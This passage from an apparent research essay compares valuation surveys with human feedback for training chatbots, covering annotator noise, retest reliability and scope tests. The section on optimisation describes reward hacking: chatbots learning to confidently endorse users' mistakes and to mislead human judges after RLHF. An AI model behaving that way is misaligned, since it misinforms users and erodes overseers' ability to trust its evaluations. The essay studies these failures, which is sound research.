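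An annotator who has no view and chooses at random will pick A half the time, which gives a gap of zero, so the model treats them as indifferent. That is reasonable if the developer only wants to know which reply to show them, since neither will disappoint them, but less so if they would care a great deal once they understood the difference.

The Bradley-Terry model can fit only some sets of answers. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C. A is then 2 points above C and should beat it 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results, and the developer knows that something other than the scores is influencing the choices.

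Ghafouri and colleagues object that these models can't separate preferences from the effects of presentation. A developer can sometimes fix this by adding a term for the effect and designing the task so that the term can be estimated from the data. Suppose annotators choose A 80% of the time when it appears first and 60% when it appears second. In log-odds, these rates are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, estimates A's real advantage, and the difference between 1.39 and that average, 0.49, estimates the benefit of appearing first. Without the effect of position, A would win about 71% of the time.

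This correction is possible only because the order varied. Modelling cannot remove an influence that was the same in every comparison, such as an instruction that makes everyone favour longer replies.

### Models for annotators who differ

Annotators also differ from one another. The simplest extension gives each annotator a sensitivity, s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (R(A) − R(B))))

When the gap in reward between two replies is 1, an annotator with s = 2 picks the better reply 88% of the time, and one with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. An annotator who chooses at random has s = 0. In the earlier example of 30 annotators with firm preferences and 70 who choose at random, the model would learn to give almost no weight to the 70. This requires many judgments from each person, because the model estimates a person's s from how well their choices match the rewards estimated from everyone's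 choices.

The same procedure can discount the preferences of a minority. If most annotators like long replies, one who consistently prefers short ones will often disagree with the shared scores. The model may then give this annotator a low s and discount their answers as noise, even though the answers reflect a clear preference.

Hidden-context models are meant to avoid this mistake. Hidden context is anything that influenced an answer but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's values or their reading of "helpful". One version assumes several types of annotator, each with its own reward scores, and estimates the types from patterns in the choices.

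Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer a reply with a joke to a plain one and choose it 73% of the time, a gap of 1 in log-odds. The other 30% find the joke upsetting and choose it only 2% of the time, a gap of about −4. The joke wins about 52% of all comparisons, so an ordinary reward model scores it slightly higher. But the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, which favours the plain reply. The results differ because the ordinary model counts each vote the same, however strongly the annotator feels.

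A distributional reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. It assigns a wide range when a reply sometimes beats excellent replies and sometimes loses to poor ones, as a joke might. A developer who wants to avoid upsetting people can train the chatbot to prefer replies whose lowest scores are still acceptable. A wide range can mean that people disagree or that the reply is hard to judge. Showing the same people the same pairs again would help distinguish the two, because people who disagree with each other will mostly repeat their own choices.

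### Noise that looks like weak preference

All these models inherit the problem that a reward gap has meaning only relative to the noise. With U for the value a person places on a reply and n for the size of the noise:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)) / n))

Suppose the difference between two replies matters four times as much to Maria as to Tom, but her judgments are also four times as noisy. If the gap between the replies and the noise are both 1 for Tom, they are both 4 for Maria, and each of them picks the better reply 73% of the time. Asking them both the same question a hundred times won't help, because every answer depends on the ratio of gap to noise, which is the same for both. These choices therefore can't distinguish a noisy annotator from one with weaker preferences.

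This makes the sensitivity s ambiguous, since a low value could mean that an annotator is careless or doesn't much mind which reply they get. It also weakens the conclusion about the joke, because the 30% who consistently rejected it may have been very upset, or mildly annoyed and very reliable. In the second case, the average gap of −0.5 exaggerates the harm.

The confusion can also distort training when some subjects are harder to judge than others. Suppose annotators can rarely tell a safe drug dose from a dangerous one and pick the safe reply only 55% of the time, while 88% pick the funnier of two jokes. The reward gap is then about 0.2 for the doses and 2 for the jokes. A chatbot trained on these scores is rewarded ten times as much for a better joke as for a safe dose, although hardly anyone would consider the joke more important.

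Developers need information from outside the comparisons to separate noise from strength of preference. Economists use price, and a developer could use waiting time, by asking how many extra seconds people would wait for the better reply and expressing every gap between replies in seconds. However, people also differ in how much they mind waiting. Developers can also use questions with known answers to measure how erratic an annotator is on matters of fact, but the same person may be more or less erratic on matters of taste. The ranking of the replies is more reliable than the size of the gaps, because if the noise is the same for every pair, it shrinks all the gaps by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

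### Whether the defence can be proved wrong

No survey is perfect, so defenders can find a fault in almost any survey that fails a test. If they look for faults only after a failure, no failure can count against the claim that good surveys work. The complaint about percentages in the bird survey has this weakness, although Hanemann's repeat put it to a test it could have failed.

The NOAA panel's rules can help because they were set before later surveys began. The panel listed signs that would make it call a survey unreliable, including many refusals, respondents who did not understand the task, and votes that people could not explain by the cost or value of the programme. It also wanted both sides in a lawsuit to approve the critical features of a survey in advance, if possible, and to settle disagreements by arbitration or experiment. Approving the questionnaire in advance would make it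 harder for a company to attack the wording after a high damage estimate, or for the government to reject a low one.

The panel's list includes answers that respond too little to the amount of damage. This creates a problem because if researchers call a survey good only when it passes a scope test, good surveys will pass scope tests by definition. A fair test has to judge a survey's design separately from its answers. Independent experts could grade questionnaires before seeing any results, then check whether those with higher grades passed scope tests more often.

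Opinion polling provides a rough example. Eckman and colleagues report that polling firms that joined an initiative to disclose their methods have been more accurate than those that did not. Careful firms may be more willing to join, so disclosure may be a sign of quality rather than its cause. The comparison is still some evidence that careful methods help, since it could have come out the other way.

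Economists still argue about individual valuation studies. McFadden and Train published a critical volume in 2017, which Whitehead reviewed. He also commented on one of its chapters, received a reply, and posted his answer to that reply in 2024.

Developers could test the defence more quickly, because they can collect new answers in weeks. Before rewriting an instruction, they could state how much more consistent they expect annotators to become, then try both versions on the same pairs. They should also check whether a model predicts new choices by the same people, since a model with enough types of annotator can fit any set of past answers, including random ones. If an annotator chooses by tossing a coin, no model will predict their next choice correctly more than half the time on average. Predicting choices made with a different layout is a harder test, because a model that has learned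 the effects of the old layout will do badly.

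## The view that valuation surveys are a poor comparison

Critics and defenders of valuation surveys disagree about what the answers measure, but both expect AI developers to learn something from the surveys. A third view is that answering a valuation survey is too different from annotating AI outputs for the comparison to help. An annotator comparing two explanations of a rental contract doesn't have to imagine an oil spill or put a price on anything, so the mistakes survey respondents make when they do those things may not predict the annotator's. But some of the differences count against AI data. Annotators often judge things they aren't equipped to judge, and developers use the answers in a way that can turn a small error into a large one.

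### What annotators can see and do

The Alaskan respondents voted on a plan for escort ships to prevent a spill that might never happen, whereas annotators read the actual replies they are judging. Even Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. This makes AI data more trustworthy on anything visible in the text, such as tone or clarity. Seeing the text doesn't help annotators judge its consequences, because a tenant may only discover that the advice was bad when the landlord objects, long after the annotator rated it.

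Annotators also choose between replies instead of pricing them, so they don't have to consider a budget or use an unfamiliar scale of money. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, cites earlier evidence that comparisons give stronger and more reliable signals than ratings, though annotators still disagree a good deal. These differences make annotation data more trustworthy about which reply people prefer, but not about how much they prefer it, because the data lacks the unit that prices gave economists.

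Asking annotators the same questions again is cheap. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days, whereas repeating the Alaskan survey took a new national sample. However, *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that companies can't require repeats or slip in questions with known answers when they collect votes from ordinary users. ChatGPT collects such votes when it occasionally shows someone two answers and asks which they prefer. Being able to repeat questions makes the data easier to check, but it doesn't make unchecked answers more trustworthy.

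Some comparisons also have a right answer, unlike a question about the value of a coastline. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer in each pair. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the accurate answer in 77% of the rest, or only about 63% of all pairs. AI annotators that could search the web chose the accurate answer about 80% of the time. A checkable answer makes the data more trustworthy only if someone checks it, and people short of time may judge the writing instead.

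### Paid work on other people's behalf

Respondents to the Alaskan survey voted once and answered one follow-up question, whereas a full-time annotator may make hundreds of judgments. Practice could improve those judgments, but annotators could also become tired or bored. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in an annotator's state as a separate source of bias that a reward model can learn. On balance, the repetition makes feedback data less trustworthy, especially if tired annotators start picking whichever reply is quicker to read, which would teach the model to be brief.

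Annotators also often judge for someone else, and whether this is a problem depends on whose judgment the developer wants. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) says annotators can extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, they were "aligning to our preferences". They compared prospective annotators' rankings with their own and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers collected the HH-RLHF dataset, they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

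If annotators are meant to apply a developer's policy, they don't need preferences of their own. The complaint about non-attitudes is then much weaker, and what matters is whether they apply the policy correctly. But Coyne notes that the InstructGPT instructions also asked for replies that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards, so even those annotators may not have known which role they had.

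Developers who want to know what users like have more reason to worry about relying on other people to rate on users' behalf. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with an AI and rated the conversation. Three outsiders then rated the transcript as if they were the user. The users' preference scores and the outsiders' average correlated at 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for conversations about factual topics. These figures are rough, because there were only about 50 conversations of each kind and the outsiders disagreed among themselves. Still, they give little support to the idea that one person can easily judge for another.

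People who judge replies to someone else's request are less reliable about whether a reply satisfies that person, but they may be more reliable about whether it is true. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study chatbots' tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies, because that person may share the mistake.

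Annotators' lack of expertise is a clearer disadvantage. An annotator can be wrong about the law, for example. Survey respondents can misunderstand an oil spill, but no expert knows better than they do what they would pay to prevent one. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality being rated. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at more than 0.6, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on which article was summarised and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had written the summary, which is what a developer would want to know.

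The experts' and crowdworkers' average ratings were both reliable by the usual standards, so a reliability check would not have revealed a problem. Expertise may not be the only reason for the gap between the groups, because the experts rated the summaries twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated them once and alone.

### What training does to a small error

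A survey's error usually stays about the same size when someone uses the result. If the Alaskan estimate of $2.8 billion was 2% too high, the damages were too high by $56 million. A government that ranks many projects by their surveyed benefits will tend to favour the ones it has overestimated, but it chooses from a short list. By contrast, a developer trains a chatbot to give the replies that the reward model scores highest out of an enormous number of possible ones, and some replies score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

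Shapira and colleagues give the idealised formula for this kind of training:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot they are sure they can stop paying rent until the boiler is fixed, but they can't. The chatbot might give a careful correction, with a true quality of 2, or a vague answer, with a true quality of 1. Very occasionally it confidently agrees, with a true quality of 0. The reward model scores the first two replies correctly, but it gives the third a 3 because annotators found it convincing.

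| β | Careful correction | Vague answer | Confident agreement | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 69% | 1% | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 64% | 20% | 16% | 1.96 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 56% | 6% | 38% | 2.31 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 2.83 | 0.34 |

Before training, the mistake raises the average reward by only 0.03, or about 2%. A court could tolerate an error of that size. Light optimisation improves the chatbot, because careful corrections replace vague answers. Under heavy optimisation, the chatbot comes to give mostly the worst reply while the average reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the reward sees what looks like steady progress. The original data would give little warning, because only about six in 1,000 comparisons between randomly drawn replies would pair the confident reply with a careful one.

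Shapira and colleagues found the same kind of error in real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the prompts, the reward model gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the mistake more often on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Optimisation amplifies whatever is in the reward, so it also makes good feedback more valuable.

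Developers can't avoid the problem by skipping the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), too much direct preference training also lowers quality, sometimes before one full pass through the data. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

Training can also make the next round of human judgments worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judging a model's answers to questions were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model had RLHF and 58.5% afterwards. For programming, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Valuation surveys have no equivalent, because what people are asked to value, such as the damage from an oil spill, doesn't change in response to their answers.

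More comparisons help with random errors, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large AI reward model in place of people, so that the true score of every reply was known. Smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's choices and tested on new prompts. The largest improvement in true score a developer could get grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed that formula exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the improvement by only 41%.

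The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let training move a chatbot further from its starting behaviour only as the data grows, at about the rate of that logarithm. But, as in a survey, more data doesn't remove a bias that all the annotators share.

### Which validity tests still matter

A court uses a valuation survey to set an amount of money, while an AI developer needs feedback data that can be used to rank replies correctly, even for prompts nobody has judged. Some of the economists' tests are therefore unimportant for AI data, and others are more demanding.

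| Question economists ask | What it becomes in AI training |
|---|---|
| Is the average amount right? | Mostly irrelevant, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing |
| Do the amounts for separate goods add up? | No direct equivalent, because annotators name no amounts |
| Do the respondents represent the public? | Essential if annotators speak for the public, unnecessary if they apply the developer's policy |
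| Do errors favour some options over others? | Stricter, because training moves the chatbot towards the options they favour |
| Does the result hold for cases outside the survey? | Stricter, because most requests to a chatbot are new |

Hypothetical bias matters less in feedback comparisons than in valuation surveys. If people say they would pay twice what they really would, and do so for everything, a damage award doubles but the ranking stays the same. A lack of real stakes may also change the ranking, but that is a separate question. On the other hand, developers can't follow the NOAA panel's rule of preferring the lower estimate when in doubt. A comparison has no equivalent cautious choice, because anything that counts against one reply counts in favour of the other.

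Whether annotators should be required to agree also depends on their role. Coyne argues that when annotators apply a policy, developers can reasonably require them to agree closely with each other or to match the developers' own labels. Neither requirement is appropriate when annotators represent a population, because removing people for disagreeing also removes some of the views the data was meant to capture.

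A judge can also discount a survey estimate, but a preference is harder to discount once a developer has trained a chatbot on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, developers should train a system to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards, because training on preferences can destroy information that no later adjustment restores. The exception is when people find the predictions too difficult to use well. For RLHF, Gans finds that training on preferences improves results if the goal is stable and the reward matches it, but makes the model less adaptable if goals vary or change.

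### Whether human feedback is becoming less important

The comparison with surveys might also matter less because developers now rely less on people, a possibility Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Lambert says in *Preference Data* that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Developers can also create some comparisons automatically. For example, they might ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that rule, and label the first poem as the better answer to the full request.

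There are good reasons for the change. AI feedback is much cheaper, and Coyne cites early studies in which it roughly matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks. Shapira and colleagues think their results support using explicit rules or oversight by AI models, to avoid inheriting annotators' biases. The argument is strong for mathematics, code and factual accuracy, where a program or a web search can often catch errors that annotators miss.

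It is weaker for safety, personalisation and evaluation, where Ghafouri and colleagues say human preferences remain central. A program can't decide whether a refusal was too blunt. In constitutional AI, an AI model judges replies by written principles, but people choose the principles, and the model learned what a word like "harmful" means from text people wrote. Some developers have asked a representative group of the public to choose the principles. This brings the task closer to a valuation survey, because those people have to judge general rules for conversations they haven't seen.

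AI judges can also miss what users care about. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted an error into each of a set of good answers and had a model revise them with and without feedback about what was wrong. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision just 55% of the time if a large model wrote it and 81% if a small model did. In real conversations, with feedback from users, the figures were 34% and 54%. Those are less certain, because another AI judge decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check.

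Developers also need human judgments to decide whether an AI judge is any good. Narayanan had AI judges of different sizes rate the 1,600 summaries. The largest judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55 on average, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but hardly changed its correlation with the crowdworkers. A developer might well have adopted the largest judge after testing it against the experts, but would have rejected it after testing it against the crowdworkers.

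## Do people give the same answer twice?

The random utility model allows for some changes of answer, but experiments are needed to show how often people change theirs. Economists have been repeating valuation questions to the same people since at least the 1980s. The evidence on AI feedback is newer, and there is much less of it.

### Repeating a valuation survey

The repeat of the Alaskan survey used a new sample, so it could not show whether any particular household would have voted the same way again. Researchers have to survey the same people twice to learn that.

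Loomis (1989), in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Contingent Valuation Method*, asked people again after nine months how much they would pay. The correlation between their first and second amounts was 0.78 among visitors and 0.42 among the general population. On average, the second amounts were not significantly higher or lower than the first, even where individual answers changed considerably. The difference between the groups fits Converse's finding that people answer more consistently about things they care about.

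Results from other studies vary widely. *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation* (Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje, 2012) cites a review of eight studies, in which correlations between people's first and second answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 over intervals of two weeks to three years. The reviewers found no clear link between reliability and the type of good, the type of question or the length of the interval.

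Choice experiments give a simpler measure, the share of choices that people repeat. Liebe and colleagues ran one by telephone on wind farms in central Germany and re-interviewed 172 of the participants eleven months later. In both interviews, each person answered the same five questions, choosing among three programmes each time. One programme was free, and the other two put some limit on the turbines, such as a greater distance from houses, in return for a charge on the monthly power bill. People repeated 59% of their choices. Only 20% repeated all five, though random answers would have produced 0.4%.

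With three options, people match by luck less often than with two. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

In the wind farm study, people gave the same answer 59% of the time, and chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.59 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or 0.38. Some of the inconsistency came from people who switched between the two paid programmes. If the two programmes count as one answer, people made the same decision about whether to pay in 75% of cases.

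The changes mostly cancelled out. The three programmes received 37%, 35% and 27% of the choices in the first round, and 35%, 37% and 28% in the second. The implied willingness to pay differed significantly between rounds for only one feature of the programmes. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews and might have given some people good reason to change their minds, but Liebe and colleagues found that people who felt affected by it, or whose finances had changed, were not noticeably less consistent than the rest.

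Having nothing at stake may explain some of the inconsistency, but people also change their answers when they have to buy what they choose. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen choose among bags of apples 12 times, then drew one of the choices at random and made everyone buy the bag they had picked, with money the researchers provided. Two weeks later the same people repeated 79% of their choices, with a kappa of 0.62. That is better than the German figure, but the interval was also much shorter. People were more likely to repeat a choice when the estimated difference in utility between the options was large, as the random utility model predicts.

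Mørkbak and Olsen also summarise studies with longer intervals, in which people repeated 64% of their choices after six months and about half after a year.

The values that economists calculate from people's choices are more stable than the choices themselves, but they can still change. Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*, gave people the same choices a year apart. Willingness to pay was stable, although the preferences estimated by the underlying model had shifted. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, surveyed people in Switzerland three times over two years about removing traces of chemicals from rivers and lakes. The most that people said they would pay stayed about the same, but the values calculated from their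 choices changed significantly. Only 304 of the original 1,000 people answered the second survey and 245 the third, so the results may not hold for those who dropped out.

*A systematic review of the reliability and validity of discrete choice experiments* (Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley, 2016) collected 87 tests of reliability, of which 39 (45%) found a significant difference. That percentage isn't the rate at which people contradict themselves, because nearly three-quarters of the reliability results came from comparing separate groups of people, and many of the tests changed something about the survey, such as the background information or the number of attributes. A significant difference can also be too small to matter to anyone using the estimate.

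### Repeating a comparison of AI replies

The most direct evidence on AI feedback comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which had ten participants judge the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. The replies answered questions the participants had once asked ChatGPT, and only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. The researchers hid the earlier answers and counted how often people preferred the same reply both times.

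| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A simple model turns these rates into error rates. As in the earlier example of people who follow a leaning most of the time, suppose a person departs from their usual answer to a comparison with probability e. Then:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

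If agreement is 0.68, then e(1 − e) is 0.16 and e is 0.20, so on this model one answer in five differs from the person's usual answer. The error rate is about 15% where the first answer was "much better" and 29% where it was "slightly better". "Error" here means only a departure from the person's usual answer, which might itself be mistaken.

The model assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult. As with Converse's figures, a mixture of firm answers (here 36%) and coin tosses (64%) would produce the same agreement, but with an average error rate of 32%. Other mixtures of easy and hard comparisons give averages between 20% and 32%, so 20% is the lowest average error rate consistent with the data if answers on the two occasions are independent.

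A person's two answers may not be independent. Anyone who remembered their first answer could repeat it without judging again, which would make the true error rate higher than the calculated one. The scoring could instead make the true rate lower than the calculated one. All the first answers favoured one of the replies, and a second answer of "about the same" would not count as a match, so a preference that had faded would be scored the same as one that had reversed.

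Ten people is also a very small sample. If we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the margin of error for the 68% runs from about 57% to 77%, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance. A real difference is still plausible, because it matches what happened with the apples.

The same calculation works for valuation studies that gave people two options. Liebe and colleagues summarise three such studies from health economics, and the table adds the German respondents' decision about whether to pay.

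| What people chose between | Interval | Same answer | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for knee injuries | 2 weeks | 86% | 8% |
| Social services for older people | 11 to 60 days | 82% | 10% |
| Arthritis medicines | Within 4 months | 76% and 87% | 14% and 7% |
| Paying or not paying to limit wind farms | 11 months | 75% | 15% |
| Two AI replies | 3 days | 68% | 20% |

People were least consistent when comparing AI replies, even though the interval before they were asked again was the shortest. This counts against the idea that annotators should be more reliable than survey respondents because they can see what they are judging, but the AI comparisons may have been harder. The options in a choice experiment can differ a great deal, for instance when one medicine works better and costs less, whereas the two AI replies came from the same capable model and may both have been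 good. The researchers did pick pairs that differed in substance, which should have made the choice easier. A fair comparison between the fields would need pairs of equal difficulty, and nobody has run one.

Participants' errors also limit how accurate a reward model can be. The researchers tested theirs only on the "much better" answers, because the others were so unstable, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. A model that always predicted each participant's usual answer would still be right only about 85% of the time, because the remaining answers are slips, so 85% is a more sensible benchmark for the reward model than 100%.

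Annotators may be more consistent when they describe replies than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale, and later in the same session rated some of the pairs again with the replies in the opposite order. Of 24 repeated ratings on each measure, 16 were the same for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form, and the two ratings never differed by more than one point. Some of this consistency could come from memory, since as few as 12 other items separated a pair from its repeat.

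### Similar prompts and different scores

Most preference datasets contain no deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones, where the same annotator had scored two texts with nearly the same meaning. They found these using software that measures similarity in meaning, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

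In PRISM, where people scored replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request was, 240 of 673 (36%) were. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both PRISM figures can be correct if a few consistent annotators supplied many of the pairs and most people supplied only one or two, but then the 56% is based on very little evidence per person. The reported average difference across all 683 pairs, 23.7 points, is harder to explain. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average.

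The share of pairs counted as inconsistent also depends on the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation no matter how consistent the annotators are. The size of the shifts is therefore more informative than the share of inconsistent pairs.

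The PluriHarms figures also come from similar requests rather than identical ones, and from only seven pairs, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers judged that one request really was more harmful, so an annotator who gave it a higher score was right to do so. The other three pairs are a better test of consistency because the researchers considered the two requests equivalent. On those, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

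One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to surface wording, but it could also reflect a lack of knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what automatic shutdown is for might think maximising power is an ordinary engineering task. Giving less weight to this person's answers would not provide the explanation they need.

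PRISM also contains some exact repeats, where the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases using their four types of answer: 25 were non-attitudes, 14 were constructed preferences, four were measurement artifacts and one was a genuine preference that had not settled. In one of the non-attitudes, an annotator scored the same "Hi there!" greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

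The 57% figure describes 44 cases that the researchers took from pairs they had already found to be inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all annotations. The researchers don't report how many exact repeats received about the same score. They also classified the cases largely by content, so inconsistent scores for a greeting counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. Even identical replies were scored in different circumstances. PRISM participants scored several models' replies at the start of a conversation, and a plain greeting might deserve a higher score next to a clumsy one than next to a warm one.

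Even allowing for these objections, a noticeable minority of scores move a long way when little or nothing has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 annotators to each compare 20 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the annotator to explain why. For each annotator, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected.

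People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people noticed a similar share of swaps, 13%. Many of Wu's participants justified a choice they had not made. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it for "specific and accurate information".

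The 91% overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant stated in the written explanation that this was not the reply they had chosen. Some people described their original choice without mentioning that a different reply was on the screen. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had objected to none of them but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have taken a swap for a website fault and carried on.

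More importantly, the experiment tested whether people could recognise their choice, not whether they would make it again. The page showed one unlabelled reply on its own, so participants had to remember which of two short texts they had preferred. People can forget which text they preferred and still have chosen it for a reason. For example, when Mørkbak and Olsen asked the apple buyers whether they had changed any answers since the first session, 68% didn't know, yet the group had repeated 79% of its choices. Even those who thought they had changed their answers matched their earlier choices 83% of the time.

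Wu would have had to show people the original pairs again to find out whether the swapped choices were arbitrary. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, because participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. People are more likely to forget a choice between two things they like about equally. Wu cites stronger evidence that preferences are constructed, from experiments in which people who were told they had chosen a certain face tended to favour it in later choices.

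In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the replies and the software records the label when the annotator clicks, so 91% is not an error rate for labels. But the experiment gives developers reason to distrust the explanations that annotators write afterwards, and to expect that few annotators would notice if a software fault recorded the wrong choice.

### Steady answers can still be wrong

Poor reliability limits validity. Under standard assumptions, the correlation between people's answers and their true values can't be higher than the square root of the reliability. If Loomis's 0.42 measures reliability, the correlation between the amounts the general population named and what they would truly pay could be at most 0.65. For the visitors, the limit is 0.88.

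Reliable answers aren't necessarily valid. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random, so it includes any consistent bias. Suppose scores for replies vary because of quality, length and random error, and each contributes a variance of 1. Reliability is (1 + 1)/3, or 67%, although only a third of the variation reflects quality. If more careful annotators cut the random part to 0.25, reliability rises to 2/2.25, or 89%, but the share that reflects quality rises only to 44%. Even with no random error, that share would be 50%, because length would account for the other half. Rakotonarivo and colleagues make the same point about valuation surveys, noting that two surveys that produce the same estimate may be equally invalid.

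Qiu and colleagues collected ratings of how similar AI replies were in form and in meaning. Annotators repeated their own ratings about equally often for both, but they agreed with one another less about meaning (0.33) than about form (0.61), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each annotator may have had a settled but different idea of "the same meaning", just as annotators can read "helpful" differently.

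## Do answers reflect how large the difference is?

An annotator can make the same choice every time and still treat a trivial improvement as equal to a vital one. Economists check for the equivalent fault in valuation surveys with a scope test, which measures whether people offer to pay more for a larger amount of a good. The most famous survey to fail this test is the shopping-mall survey about birds that Carson criticised.

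### The bird study

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) ran the test in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Exxon, which expected to face a damage claim based on a survey, funded the work. One of the economists had read in a newspaper that more birds had died in waste-oil ponds along a migration route than in the Exxon Valdez spill. The team chose the ponds because they were simple to explain and less likely than the spill to stir strong feelings.

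Each shopper saw only one of the three numbers of birds (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000) and wrote down the most they would pay to save that many. Desvousges expected the survey to pass easily and was surprised when the groups gave "essentially the same answer".

Before comparing the groups, the team excluded 29% of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because people gave no figure or refused to pay as a protest. That is a large share, but other rules for cleaning the data led to the same conclusion. A companion experiment produced similar results. In it, some people valued a programme to reduce the harm from oil spills under 50,000 gallons, and others valued one that covered spills of every size. Carson's objection about percentages of the bird population doesn't apply to this experiment, but it has attracted far less attention.

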